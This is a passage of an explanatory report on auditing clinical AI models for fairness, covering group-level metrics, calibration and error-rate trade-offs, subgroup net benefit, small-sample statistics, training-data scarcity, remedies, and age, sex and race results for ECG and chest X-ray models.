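*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a measure for this problem called the group-level AUC. It uses every pair of one patient with the disease and one without in which at least one patient belongs to the group. The paper also defines a version for outcomes that happen over time, based on the concordance index, which measures how often the patient who had the event sooner also had the higher score.

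They applied both to PREVENT, an equation that estimates the ten-year risk of heart attack and other disease caused by narrowed arteries. The test set had 166,088 American patients, 2,934 of whom developed such disease.

| Group | AUC within group | Group-level AUC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
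| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group columns show almost no difference by race or ethnicity. The group-level columns show clear differences, but AUC and concordance give opposite results. PREVENT performs worst for Hispanic and Asian patients by group-level AUC and best by group-level concordance, while the reverse is true for patients with public insurance. Wang and colleagues call the patterns related but not identical and don't explain the reversal. Until someone does, the table is a reason to examine rankings across groups but a poor basis for saying which group PREVENT performs badly for.

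The measure can also miss a model that underestimates risk for everyone in a group. The group's sick members rank too low against healthy patients from other groups, but its healthy members also rank low against sick patients from other groups, which the measure counts as correct, so the errors can cancel out. Case mix affects the measure too, because even a model that estimates risk exactly will often rank a sick patient from a low-risk group below a healthy one from a high-risk group. Before this version appeared, Matos and colleagues advised against using the older cross-group measures without further study.

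Most audits can find the problem with simpler tools. In the four-patient example, sensitivity at the shared threshold is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 2. In a larger group like M's, a calibration plot would show the disease occurring more often than the model predicted.

### Equal calibration and equal error rates

When prevalence differs between groups, a model generally can't be calibrated in every group and also make mistakes at the same rate in each, though it seems reasonable to want both.

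Suppose a model that issues alerts has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both sexes, and the prevalence in each sex matches the New York test set.

| Per 1,000 patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have low ejection fraction | 124 | 230 |
| Correct alerts (80% of these) | 99 | 184 |
| False alerts (10% of the rest) | 88 | 77 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 53% | 71% |

The error rates are equal, but an alert is less likely to be correct for a woman than for a man. To raise the share of women's alerts that are correct to 71% while still catching 80% of their cases, the model would have to cut its false alert rate among healthy women from 10% to just under 5%, which would make the error rates unequal. Only a model that raised no false alerts could have equal error rates and also be equally reliable when it alerts for men and women.

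The same conflict affects the scores themselves. In a calibrated model, the average score in a group equals the group's prevalence, *p*. Let *a* be the average score of patients with the disease and *b* the average score of those without it. Then:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = *p*

which rearranges to:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / (1 − *a*)

If *a* and *b* are the same for women and men, the right-hand side is the same, so the prevalence must be the same. When the prevalence differs, the average score for either sick patients or healthy patients must differ between women and men. The exception is a perfect model, which gives every sick patient a 1 and every healthy patient a 0.

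So an auditor who tests enough kinds of equality will always find a violation, and a developer may well find a kind that the model satisfies. The choice of which kind to require must depend on the decision the model informs, which for an ECG model favours equal sensitivity. At the rates in the table, equal sensitivity means about 19 scans for every ten cases found among women, compared with 14 among men.

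### Sixty-two measures

Matos and colleagues reviewed research on fairness in clinical prediction published between 2014 and 2024. After screening 820 records and following up references, they found 62 different fairness measures in 41 studies. Only 18 of the 62 came from work on health care, and many of the rest came from work on problems such as predicting reoffending or scoring loan applicants.

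Fifteen of the measures don't depend on whether the predictions were right. The best known requires the model to flag the same share of each group, and is close to the one Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An chose as their main test of fairness. A model that made no mistakes would fail it whenever prevalence differs between groups. It makes more sense when the auditor distrusts the recorded outcomes, as with the health costs that Obermeyer and colleagues investigated.

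For the other 47, which compare performance, Matos and colleagues give fairly blunt advice:

| Comparison between groups | Advice |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended, together with a measure of calibration |
| Calibration summaries | Use with caution, and show a calibration plot for each group |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Use with caution, and report both |
| Equalised odds (sensitivity and specificity combined in one figure) | Avoid, although it is widely used |
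| AUPRC, F1 score, overall accuracy | Avoid |

Matos and colleagues also question whether equality should be the goal. A model with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 in two groups has the same gap as one with 0.70 and 0.60, but the second may be too weak to use in either group. They would set a minimum acceptable performance that every group has to reach. This avoids the known problem of developers closing a gap by making the model worse for the group it served well. But even if every group reaches the minimum, the hospital may still be widening a health gap if one group benefits much less, and they accept that this can matter.

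### Subgroup net benefit

Of the 62 measures, only one tries to count what patients gain. It builds on net benefit, a standard way to weigh correct alerts against false ones:

net benefit = (correct alerts − false alerts × *w*) / number of patients

The weight *w* equals *t* / (1 − *t*), where *t* is the alert threshold. At a threshold of 10%, *w* is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel one correct alert.

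Net benefit works for comparing two models on the same patients, but it is misleading for comparing different groups of patients. With the alerts in the table above and a threshold of 10%, it is 0.089 for women and 0.175 for men. The error rates are identical, but net benefit is about twice as high for men because more of them are ill. Doing nothing gives every group a net benefit of zero, although it does the most harm to the group with the most disease.

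Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put the burden of disease back into the formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. The score is 1 for a group in which nobody has the disease and 0 for a group in which everybody has it and nobody gets treatment.

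They tried the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database, using a model that selects people at risk of type 2 diabetes for a diet and exercise programme. The threshold was a 15% risk of diabetes within five years, and λ was 0.58, the reduction in risk that one such programme had achieved. The figures below are per 10,000 people, so a figure of 10,000 would mean a group with no diabetes.

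| Ethnic group | No programme | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The last column is the most useful, because the levels mostly reflect how common diabetes is in each group. Asian participants start furthest behind and gain most, so the gap between them and White participants shrinks by 48 per 10,000 (95% interval 32 to 66). A version of the model that left out ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian participants, and their result was 32 per 10,000 lower. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tested a policy of choosing 5% of people at random. It narrowed the gap by 25 per 10,000 but left both groups worse off than no programme, so a narrower gap is not always an improvement.

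Their other example is lung cancer screening, where scans may be limited. If only 3% of people could have a scan, a hospital could set a lower threshold for people in the most deprived fifth of areas. Across the sensible choices of threshold, the overall benefit changed by only 0.8 per 10,000, while the result for the most deprived fifth changed by 4.2, so favouring that group reduced the overall benefit very little.

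In a summary of the journal version, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers report the measure routinely. That may be premature for AI-ECG. An echocardiogram doesn't treat anyone, so λ would have to cover everything that follows the scan. Trials haven't yet shown how much patients gain, so the result would depend heavily on a guess at λ. Matos and colleagues see promise in the measure but want more testing on real data.

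### Twenty-five patients

Figures for small groups are often not accurate enough to compare. The New York test set includes 153 Asian patients. Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.5% for them, the highest of any racial group, with a 95% interval from 87.3% to 96.7%. That interval includes the figures for Hispanic patients (89.5%) and White patients (88.6%), so the higher figure is not evidence that the model works best for Asian patients.

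Sensitivity is harder still to measure, because it depends only on the patients who have the disease. Prevalence among the Asian patients is 16.3%, which makes about 25 cases. For a sensitivity *s* measured on *n* cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

If the model catches 20 of the 25, *s* is 0.8. The square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 25 is 0.08, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.157, or about 16 percentage points either way. The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives a range from 59% to 93%.

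Turning the formula round shows how many cases a given margin *m* requires:

*n* = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *m*²

For a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 cases. At a prevalence of 16.3%, finding that many cases would require about 1,500 Asian patients. Asian patients make up 2.8% of the test set, so an ordinary sample from the same hospital would need nearly 54,000 patients, ten times the size of the present test set. Halving the margin would require four times as many patients.

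Comparing two groups is less precise than measuring either one, and the smaller group limits the precision most. The test set has about 256 White patients with low ejection fraction. If the model detects 80% of them, its sensitivity in Asian patients would have to be 25 to 30 percentage points lower for a standard test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. The test could easily miss the gap even if the model failed to detect nearly half of the Asian patients with the disease.

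### No significant difference

A finding of "no significant difference" often means that the groups were too small to reveal one. In Roy and colleagues' simulated age bands, for example, the test could reliably detect only very large gaps. Shafiq and colleagues report overlapping confidence intervals for 20 of the 21 pairs of groups, but they state that overlap is not a test of equal performance.

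Groups can also differ when their confidence intervals overlap. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the AUROC intervals for women and men overlap slightly, between 88.0% and 88.5%. But the interval for the difference, calculated from the two published intervals, runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points and excludes zero. Comparing separate intervals overstates the uncertainty of the difference, because both estimates are unlikely to be off by the full margin of error in opposite directions.

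To show that a model performs about equally well in two groups, an auditor checks that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin fixed in the audit plan, called an equivalence margin. Often the only concern is that the model does worse in one group. The auditor can then use a noninferiority test, which requires only the unfavourable end of the interval to stay within the margin. Both tests reverse the usual burden of proof, so a model can fail because the sample is too small.

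Pigot and colleagues converted five models into simple scoring charts and used a noninferiority test to check whether the charts were nearly as good. They decided beforehand that each chart had to keep at least 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUROC exceeded 0.5, the value expected from guessing. For a model with an AUROC of 0.64, this meant the chart's confidence interval could not extend below 0.626. All five full-length charts passed. Among five shorter charts, two had estimates above the threshold but failed because their intervals extended below it. They also compared the charts with three other types of model without setting a margin, and they acknowledge that those comparisons can't establish equivalence.

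Both models scored the same patients, so much of the chance variation cancelled out in the comparison. A subgroup audit compares different patients, such as women and men, so none of that variation cancels out.

Suppose a hospital requires sensitivity of at least 75% in every group, 5 points below its target of 80%, and the model's true sensitivity in one group is 80%. To have a four-in-five chance of showing that the model meets the requirement in that group, the audit needs about 500 cases. That is twice as many as it needs to estimate sensitivity with a margin of error of 5 points. Finding 500 cases among Asian patients in New York would require an audit of about 3,100 people.

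### Many comparisons

Zhou and colleagues report results for 16 groups by age, sex, race and care setting. An auditor who ran 16 independent tests at the usual 5% level on a model with no real differences between groups would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 16 would need a p-value below 0.003. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, and so on. The largest p-value below its limit counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.029, 0.20 and 0.60, one gap is significant under Bonferroni and three are under Benjamini–Hochberg.

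Shafiq and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.929 in Black patients and 0.892 in White patients, with intervals that barely overlap. A rough calculation from those intervals gives a p-value of about 0.01. That would count as a difference on its own, but not after a Bonferroni correction for 21 comparisons.

Both corrections make real gaps harder to find, which is a serious drawback when the groups are already small. In a safety audit, missing a real failure may do more harm than investigating a false one. A sensible compromise is to correct only for the few main comparisons named in the audit plan and to treat the rest as findings to investigate further.

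### Borrowing strength from other groups

Partial pooling is a different response to small numbers. It moves each group's result towards the overall result, and moves small groups furthest because their figures are the least reliable. The group's own figure gets this weight:

weight = *d*² / (*d*² + *e*²)

Here *d* is the standard deviation of true sensitivity across groups, and *e* is the standard error of the group's measured sensitivity. Suppose overall sensitivity is 80%, *d* is 5 points, and the model catches 15 of 25 cases in one group, or 60%. The standard error is about 9.8 points, so the group's own result gets a weight of 25 / (25 + 96), or 0.21. The pooled estimate is 80 − 0.21 × 20, or about 76%. If the model had caught 150 of 250 cases, the weight would be 0.72 and the estimate about 66%.

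Pooling stops an auditor from overreacting to a few unlucky cases, and it helps with combinations such as older Asian women, where the numbers are tiny. But it assumes that the groups are broadly alike, which is what the audit is supposed to test. If the model truly catches only 60% of cases in the small group, pooling makes the failure look milder by moving the estimate toward the results for patients the model serves well. *d* is also hard to estimate, because most audits have only five or six racial categories. A report that gives the pooled figure should therefore give the raw figure and the number of cases beside it.

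### Groups too small to judge

No statistical method can make an audit reliable for a group with almost no patients in the data. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined six public collections of echocardiograms used to build and test AI. They found no description of how the patients' race or sex was recorded. In every collection with race data, White patients made up at least 40% of the total and no other named group exceeded 20%. American Indian and Pacific Islander patients were always below 2%.

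They then tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, on 599 labelled scans from Tufts Medical Center in Boston. Of these, 505 came from White patients, 43 from Asian patients, 27 from Black patients and 17 from Latino patients. Each of the dataset's three official test sets contains only four or five scans from Black patients.

| Group | AUROC of the Tufts model in the three test sets | 95% interval |
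|---|---|---|
| White | 0.93, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Black | 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Asian | 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

An interval from 0 to 1 rules nothing out. The other model, from Yale, had an AUROC of 1.00 for Latino patients in two test sets and 0.00 in the third, where there were three scans. Depending on the test set, a developer could have concluded that the model was perfect for Latino patients or wrong every time.

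Stenosis was also less common in the Black patients' scans, which further complicates the comparison. 41% of them showed no stenosis, against 18% of the White patients' scans. Even the comparison by sex was inconclusive. Both models did slightly better on the 254 scans from women than on the 338 from men, but the differences were not significant. None of the racial differences were significant either, even before correction for multiple tests.

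Feeney and colleagues conclude that there is insufficient evidence that the models work in these groups, and an audit report should put it the same way. "No disparity found" would suggest that somebody had been able to look. Nor do the results show that the models fail Black or Latino patients. (Whether having few such patients in the training data makes a model worse for them is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

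Better records can help a little. When Feeney and colleagues rechecked the Tufts hospital records, they found that most of the patients an earlier summary had listed as "other" were Asian or had no recorded race. But correcting labels won't bring a group of 27 scans up to several hundred. Feeney's team suggests that hospitals deliberately recruit patients from the smallest groups, since a larger random sample would probably add very few of them.

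## Does scarce training data make a model worse for a minority group?

Recruiting more patients from small groups would make an audit more reliable. It could also improve the model for those patients, but only if a shortage of training data limits its performance on them. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

### What training minimises

A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal settings until its average error on the training records is as low as possible. If a minority group supplies 3% of the records, then:

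average error = 0.97 × majority error + 0.03 × minority error

Cutting the minority's error from 20% to 10% lowers the average error by 0.3 percentage points, about as much as cutting the majority's error from 20% to 19.7%.

This imbalance does no harm if the same signs point to disease in both groups, because what the model learns from the majority also applies to the minority. It does harm when the signs differ. Suppose a simple model flags a patient whenever one interval on the ECG exceeds a cut-off, and the best cut-off is 120 milliseconds for men and 110 for women. Suppose also that the error in each sex grows with the square of the distance from its best cut-off. If 3% of the training records come from women, the average error is lowest at a cut-off of 119.7 milliseconds, which is almost ideal for men but nearly 10 too high for women. With equal numbers of men and women, the cut-off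 would be 115, which is 5 milliseconds from the best value for each sex.

A neural network can avoid this compromise. If the rest of the ECG reveals the patient's sex, the network can learn one rule for men and another for women. (A later section covers how well models detect such traits.) The number of women then matters more than their share, because the network needs enough examples to learn the rule for women. Three per cent of the 72,475 recordings Zhou and colleagues used for training would be about 2,200, while the same share of a 1,000-patient study would be 30 patients, only a few of them with the disease.

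A model can be biased even when the groups in its training data are equal in size, if disease is more common in one of them. If most of the sick patients are men, a network can lower its average error by treating signs of male anatomy as signs of disease, and it will then miss sick women. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* tested this with photoacoustic images, which use light and sound to show blood vessels. In its training sets, arterial disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. The networks came to rely on sex, though the test pool held only 40 cases.

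### Is it scarcity or something else?

A model can perform badly on a small group for reasons that more data won't fix. For example, the group's labels may be less accurate. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two public X-ray collections, which software had labelled from the written reports. Each radiologist agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels, and in most disputed cases the original report supported the radiologist. If such errors are more common in one group, training on extra records with the same errors will teach the model the same mistakes.

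Equipment can also differ between groups. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network that correctly identified which of four collections an X-ray came from more than 98% of the time. Scanners and image processing evidently make images easy to distinguish by source, so if one group's images come mostly from one hospital, a gap that looks demographic may come from the equipment. Some groups also contain patients who are harder to tell apart, which is the case-mix problem described in the previous section.

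A learning curve helps separate these causes. The developer trains the model several times with different numbers of minority records, keeps everything else the same, and measures how many minority cases the model misses. Suppose it misses 40% with 500 records, 30% with 1,000 and 25% with 2,000. Each doubling brings half the improvement of the last, so if that pattern continues, the miss rate will level off at about 20%. If the model misses 15% of cases in the majority, scarcity accounts for about half of the present 10-point gap. Closing the other half would require better labels, better equipment or new information about the patients.

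### Experiments with chest X-rays

The best-known experiment kept the training set the same size and changed only the share of women. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. They built training sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women and gave the male and female sets the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and tested each model on men and women separately.

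Models trained on images of only one sex performed consistently worse on the other. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training images, the models' average AUROC for that sex across the diseases was significantly lower than with balanced data. The main article shows the drop in box plots but doesn't give a single figure for its size. The pattern also appeared with two other network architectures and in a second dataset, CheXpert.

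Balanced training, however, worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone, with no significant loss in performance. Error for a sex was already near the flat part of the learning curve when that sex supplied 50% of the images, but not at 25%. These percentages apply only to these collections, and 25% might be enough in one ten times larger.

Rafferty and Rajan left the mix of patients roughly unchanged, so their study is often a better guide to ordinary practice. They trained a network on each of three public collections to predict five diseases and a "no finding" label, and broke down the results by age and sex. Each cell below gives a group's share of the collection, then the AUROC for that group.

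| Group | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 19.1%, 0.597 | 31.8%, 0.851 | 6.3%, 0.682 |
| 40 to 64 | 48.6%, 0.883 | 56.3%, 0.938 | 31.1%, 0.966 |
| 65 and over | 32.3%, 0.746 | 11.9%, 0.612 | 62.6%, 0.824 |
| Women | 34.4%, 0.798 | 45.4%, 0.901 | 52.9%, 0.913 |
| Men | 65.6%, 0.853 | 54.6%, 0.933 | 47.1%, 0.958 |

The paper says that performance was worst for patients under 40 in all three collections and attributes this to their small numbers. In ChestX-ray14, though, performance was much worse for patients aged 65 and over than for those under 40. Scarcity could still explain this, since the older patients were the smallest group there. The explanation fits PadChest poorly, because patients aged 65 and over are twice as numerous as those aged 40 to 64 but have a much lower AUROC, and women are the majority but have worse results than men.

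The PadChest figure for young patients is also uncertain. The test set has only about 130 images from people under 40. Only about five images, across all ages, show a collapsed lung, yet that condition makes up a sixth of the average.

*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that the amount of data from each group explains everything. It examined a model that learns from images and text together, and found especially large gaps on the label "no finding" between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 in a Boston X-ray collection. The two groups were of similar size, with 49,353 and 53,935 in the analysis. Case mix may well contribute, because completely clear X-rays are probably much rarer after 80.

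### An experiment with ECGs

Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, ran an experiment on ECGs much like that of Larrazabal and colleagues and found no comparable harm. The task was to detect an ejection fraction below 40%. They used 44,815 ECGs, one per patient, from three American health systems, each with an echocardiogram within 30 days.

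Hsieh and colleagues' network is a foundation model, meaning that it first learned from unlabelled data, in this case 983,200 ECGs from three public sources. The program cut each ten-second recording into 600 short pieces, hid three-quarters of them, and trained the network to reconstruct the hidden pieces from the rest. This taught the network what ECGs look like without using any diagnoses. The researchers then trained it to detect low ejection fraction using ECGs from men only, women only or a mixture, with the same total number each time.

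| Tested on | Trained on men | Trained on women | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (4,300) | 0.882 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| Men (4,663) | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.880 |

Women had the highest AUROC when the model had trained only on men. The order within each row is the same for AUPRC. A likely reason is that low ejection fraction is more common in men. If the ratio of male to female cases resembled the one in the New York test set, the men-only training set had nearly twice as many examples of the disease as a women-only set of the same size. Hsieh and colleagues describe balancing only the total number of ECGs, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues had balanced the number of cases between the sexes.

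The experiment by race gave even smaller differences.

| Tested on | Trained on White patients | Trained on all others | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (4,440) | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.910 |
| Black (558) | 0.925 | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Asian (925) | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.925 |
| Other (3,040) | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.911 |

Small differences in these tables aren't very reliable. The published AUROC interval for women under women-only training is 0.862 to 0.867, but a standard formula gives a margin of at least 0.02 either way for a test set of this size. The two experiments should also have nearly the same mixed training sets and test patients, yet the AUROC is about 0.88 in the first table and at least 0.91 in the second. Hsieh and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is larger than most of the effects they were looking for. Given these results, unbalanced training is unlikely to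 lower this model's AUROC greatly, but it could easily lower it by 0.02 or 0.03.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

The most obvious difference between the two studies is pretraining. When Hsieh and colleagues trained "on men only", their network had already been pretrained on a very large, mixed set of ECGs and only had to learn which patterns go with a weak heart. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, so all the chest images it learned from came from one sex.

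The effect of scarce training data also depends on the disease. A chest X-ray shows the body's outline, including breast tissue that can partly cover the lungs, and Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to such differences in anatomy. ECGs also differ between the sexes, but the changes that accompany a weak left ventricle may be similar enough for a model to learn them from either sex.

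These two studies don't show how much each explanation contributes. A direct test would train the same ECG network three ways: without pretraining, after pretraining on men alone, and after pretraining on both sexes. If only the last version worked as well for women as for men, scarcity would still be a problem, and pretraining would have hidden it. Until someone runs this test, the ECG result is weak support for a hospital that trains a smaller model from scratch on unbalanced records. There is little other evidence to draw on because, as Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) point out in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*, most research on bias in medical imaging concerns chest X-rays.

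### Collecting more data

Collecting more records from the small group is the safest remedy for a true shortage. The cost falls mainly on whoever pays for recruitment and scans. The model's performance for other patients drops little, and in the X-ray experiment it did not drop significantly even when minority images replaced theirs.

New data can also go into a second round of training. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI erkennt Lage von Beatmungsschläuchen bei Säuglingen nach zusätzlichem Training genauer* (2026) reports that an AI system located infants' breathing tubes more accurately after additional training. Privacy often makes it hard to get data on such groups, though idw's *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026) reports that researchers have closed a data gap in children's medicine without breaching privacy. A second round can make the model lose some of what it learned before, so the developer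 should mix in some of the old records and test the model on adults again.

Collecting more data doesn't help patients whose condition the model isn't trained to detect. In an interview published by KIT (2026), a German university, the researcher Nora Weinberger notes that studies badly under-represent the most common form of heart failure in women. The ejection fraction is usually normal in that form, so a model trained to detect low ejection fraction would usually miss these women, however many were in its training data.

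### Reweighting and training for the worst-off group

Reweighting makes each minority record count more in training. If the groups are split 97% to 3%, weighting each minority record by about 32 gives them equal influence. In the cut-off example, this moves the cut-off from 119.7 to 115 milliseconds, which improves results for women and worsens them for men.

The weights also make training less stable, because a few records now carry half the influence. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

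effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

After reweighting, 9,700 majority records and 300 minority records would estimate a quantity that is the same in both groups only about as precisely as 1,160 unweighted records, so reweighting does more harm than good when the groups don't really differ.

Another method doesn't take group size into account. At each training step, it calculates the average error in every group and adjusts the model mainly to help the group with the highest error. This protects a small group from neglect, but it works badly when that group's error can't fall much. Suppose faulty labels keep the minority's error at 20% or more, while the majority's could be 10%. The method will let the majority's error rise to almost 20% for a trivial reduction in the minority's. The model can also memorise the training examples from a very small group, which makes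 its error on them very low without improving its predictions for new patients.

Developers can instead add a penalty to the training error when results differ between groups. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) compared this with reweighting in models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Reweighting did better when the groups were very unequal in size. The study covered only one disease and treated each characteristic separately.

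Correcting for several characteristics at once can reduce a model's performance. *FairEnc* (2026), also on glaucoma, reports the AUROC by race for a method that corrects for different combinations of race, sex, ethnicity and language.

| Corrected for | Overall | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 73.3% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| Race and ethnicity | 71.3% | 74.7% | 71.6% | 71.0% |
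| Race and sex | 68.6% | 69.4% | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| Race and language | 61.9% | 62.6% | 63.2% | 60.6% |

Adding language to the correction lowered accuracy by 8 to 14 points in every racial group. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the results had a spread of about 10 points around the overall figure in the last row. The gap between racial groups in the share of patients flagged also widened, from 2.9 to 10.1 points.

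### A reported gain without a loss

CMAC-MMD, a method that Yupeng Zhang, Adam Dunn and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, appears to avoid this trade-off (Yesil Science, *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps*, 2026). It trains a model to make diagnoses with similar confidence across groups defined by combinations of characteristics such as age and sex. It uses those characteristics only during training, so a clinic doesn't need to supply them.

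| Task | Training images | Gap in sensitivity, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 10,015 in the full dataset | 50 to 26 points | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Glaucoma | 10,000 in the full dataset | 41 to 31 points | 0.71 to 0.72 |

Yesil Science concludes that improving fairness need not reduce accuracy. The figures support this for overall accuracy on these two tasks, but they don't show which groups gained. A gap can also narrow because sensitivity falls in the best-served group, even if AUROC rises. Combined groups are often tiny, so chance may explain part of the gap. Even so, the remaining gaps are large. A 26-point gap could mean that a model finds 90% of skin cancers in one group and 64% in another.

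### Synthetic patients and separate models

When images from real patients are scarce, a developer can generate artificial ones and add the best to the training set. In a common method, one network produces images while a second classifies images as real or artificial, and training the two against each other improves both. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, cites a model whose AUROC on outside data rose from 0.836 to 0.933 with this method.

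That result concerns new hospitals and may not apply to minority groups. A generator trained on images from 30 patients can produce variations of them, but it has no information about how the disease looks in thousands of other patients. It may also copy features of the majority into the new images, and the model would then learn the wrong signs for the minority. Adding artificial images does little harm to other groups if the developer keeps all the real ones. Artificial images shouldn't be used in the test set, because they would only measure the model's agreement with the generator.

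Separate models remove the compromise because each group gets its own rule. However, each model learns from fewer patients, which hurts the smallest group most, and the clinic has to know which model to use for each person. *CoAt-Mixer* reports three versions of an ECG model for thickened heart muscle.

| Training data | Patients with the condition | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sexes | 3,409 | 24,008 | 0.836 |
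| Men | 862 | 13,329 | 0.826 |
| Women | 2,547 | 10,679 | 0.772 |

The combined model scores highest, but its test set contains both sexes, and the condition is almost four times as common among the women. A model given only each patient's sex would already have an AUROC of about 0.68 on such data. A fair comparison would test the combined model on men and women separately. A shortage of cases can't explain why the women's model did worse than the men's, because the women's model was trained on three times as many.

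### Does the remedy work at another hospital?

A model that treats groups equally where its developers trained it may not do so elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six chest X-ray collections from around the world. Retraining could narrow the gaps between groups, but Lab Manager reports that the corrections worked best on the same types of patients as in the training data.

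One possible reason, which Trafton explains in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, is that the models seem to use race, sex and age as shortcuts to a diagnosis. How well a shortcut works varies by hospital. If older patients are three times as likely as younger ones to have an enlarged heart at one hospital, but only slightly more likely at another, a correction that cancels the effect of age at the first will be the wrong size at the second.

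Later ECG evidence addresses this only indirectly. Hsieh and colleagues also tested their models on 54,636 patients in the EchoNext data, where AUROCs ranged from 0.823 to 0.917 across training sets and sexes, and 0.822 to 0.917 across training sets and races. They varied who was in the training data but didn't apply a fairness correction, so the test doesn't show whether such a correction would still work on a new dataset.

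Rafferty and Rajan's results show that a narrow gap in sensitivity between groups can be misleading when a model is moved to a new hospital. Their network, trained on PadChest images from Spain, had an AUROC of 0.944 on PadChest and 0.646 on CheXpert images from California. At the original alert thresholds, its average specificity fell from 72% to under 5%, so it flagged nearly every healthy patient. A model that flags nearly everyone has almost the same sensitivity in every group, so an auditor at the second hospital who compared only sensitivity would conclude that the model had become fairer.

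## What have audits found by age, sex and race?

ECG models tend to be less accurate in older patients. The models' overall results usually differ little by race, but one audit found a large gap among young Black patients. Results for chest X-ray and hospital-record models are more mixed.

### Older patients and the ECG

For *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (2023), Kaur, Hughes and colleagues trained a neural network at Stanford to predict heart failure up to five years ahead. They used ECGs that doctors had ordered for clinical reasons and excluded patients who already had heart failure. They tested the network on one ECG from each of 160,312 patients. Its AUROC was 0.80 in patients aged 40 or under and 0.66 in those over 80.

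Other ECG models show smaller declines. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease*, a review, gives figures from a study of 77,163 patients for a 2022 model of heart valve disease. The table also includes Zhou and colleagues' low ejection fraction model and Columbia's public baseline model, which Otabor and colleagues tested in Boston on any structural heart disease.

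| Target condition | Model | Tested in | AUROC, youngest band | AUROC, oldest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure within five years | Stanford | Stanford | 0.80 (40 or under) | 0.66 (over 80) |
| Valve disease | 2022 model | Several centres | 0.81 (18–60) | 0.73 (81 and over) |
| Any structural heart disease | Columbia baseline | Boston | 0.773 (under 65) | 0.732 (80 and over) |
| Low ejection fraction | Zhou | Boston | 0.895 (18–59) | 0.835 (80 and over) |
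| Low ejection fraction | Columbia baseline | Boston | 0.830 (18–59) | 0.779 (80 and over) |
| Low ejection fraction | Zhou | New York | 0.874 (18–59) | 0.873 (80 and over) |
| Low ejection fraction | Columbia baseline | New York | 0.852 (18–59) | 0.835 (80 and over) |

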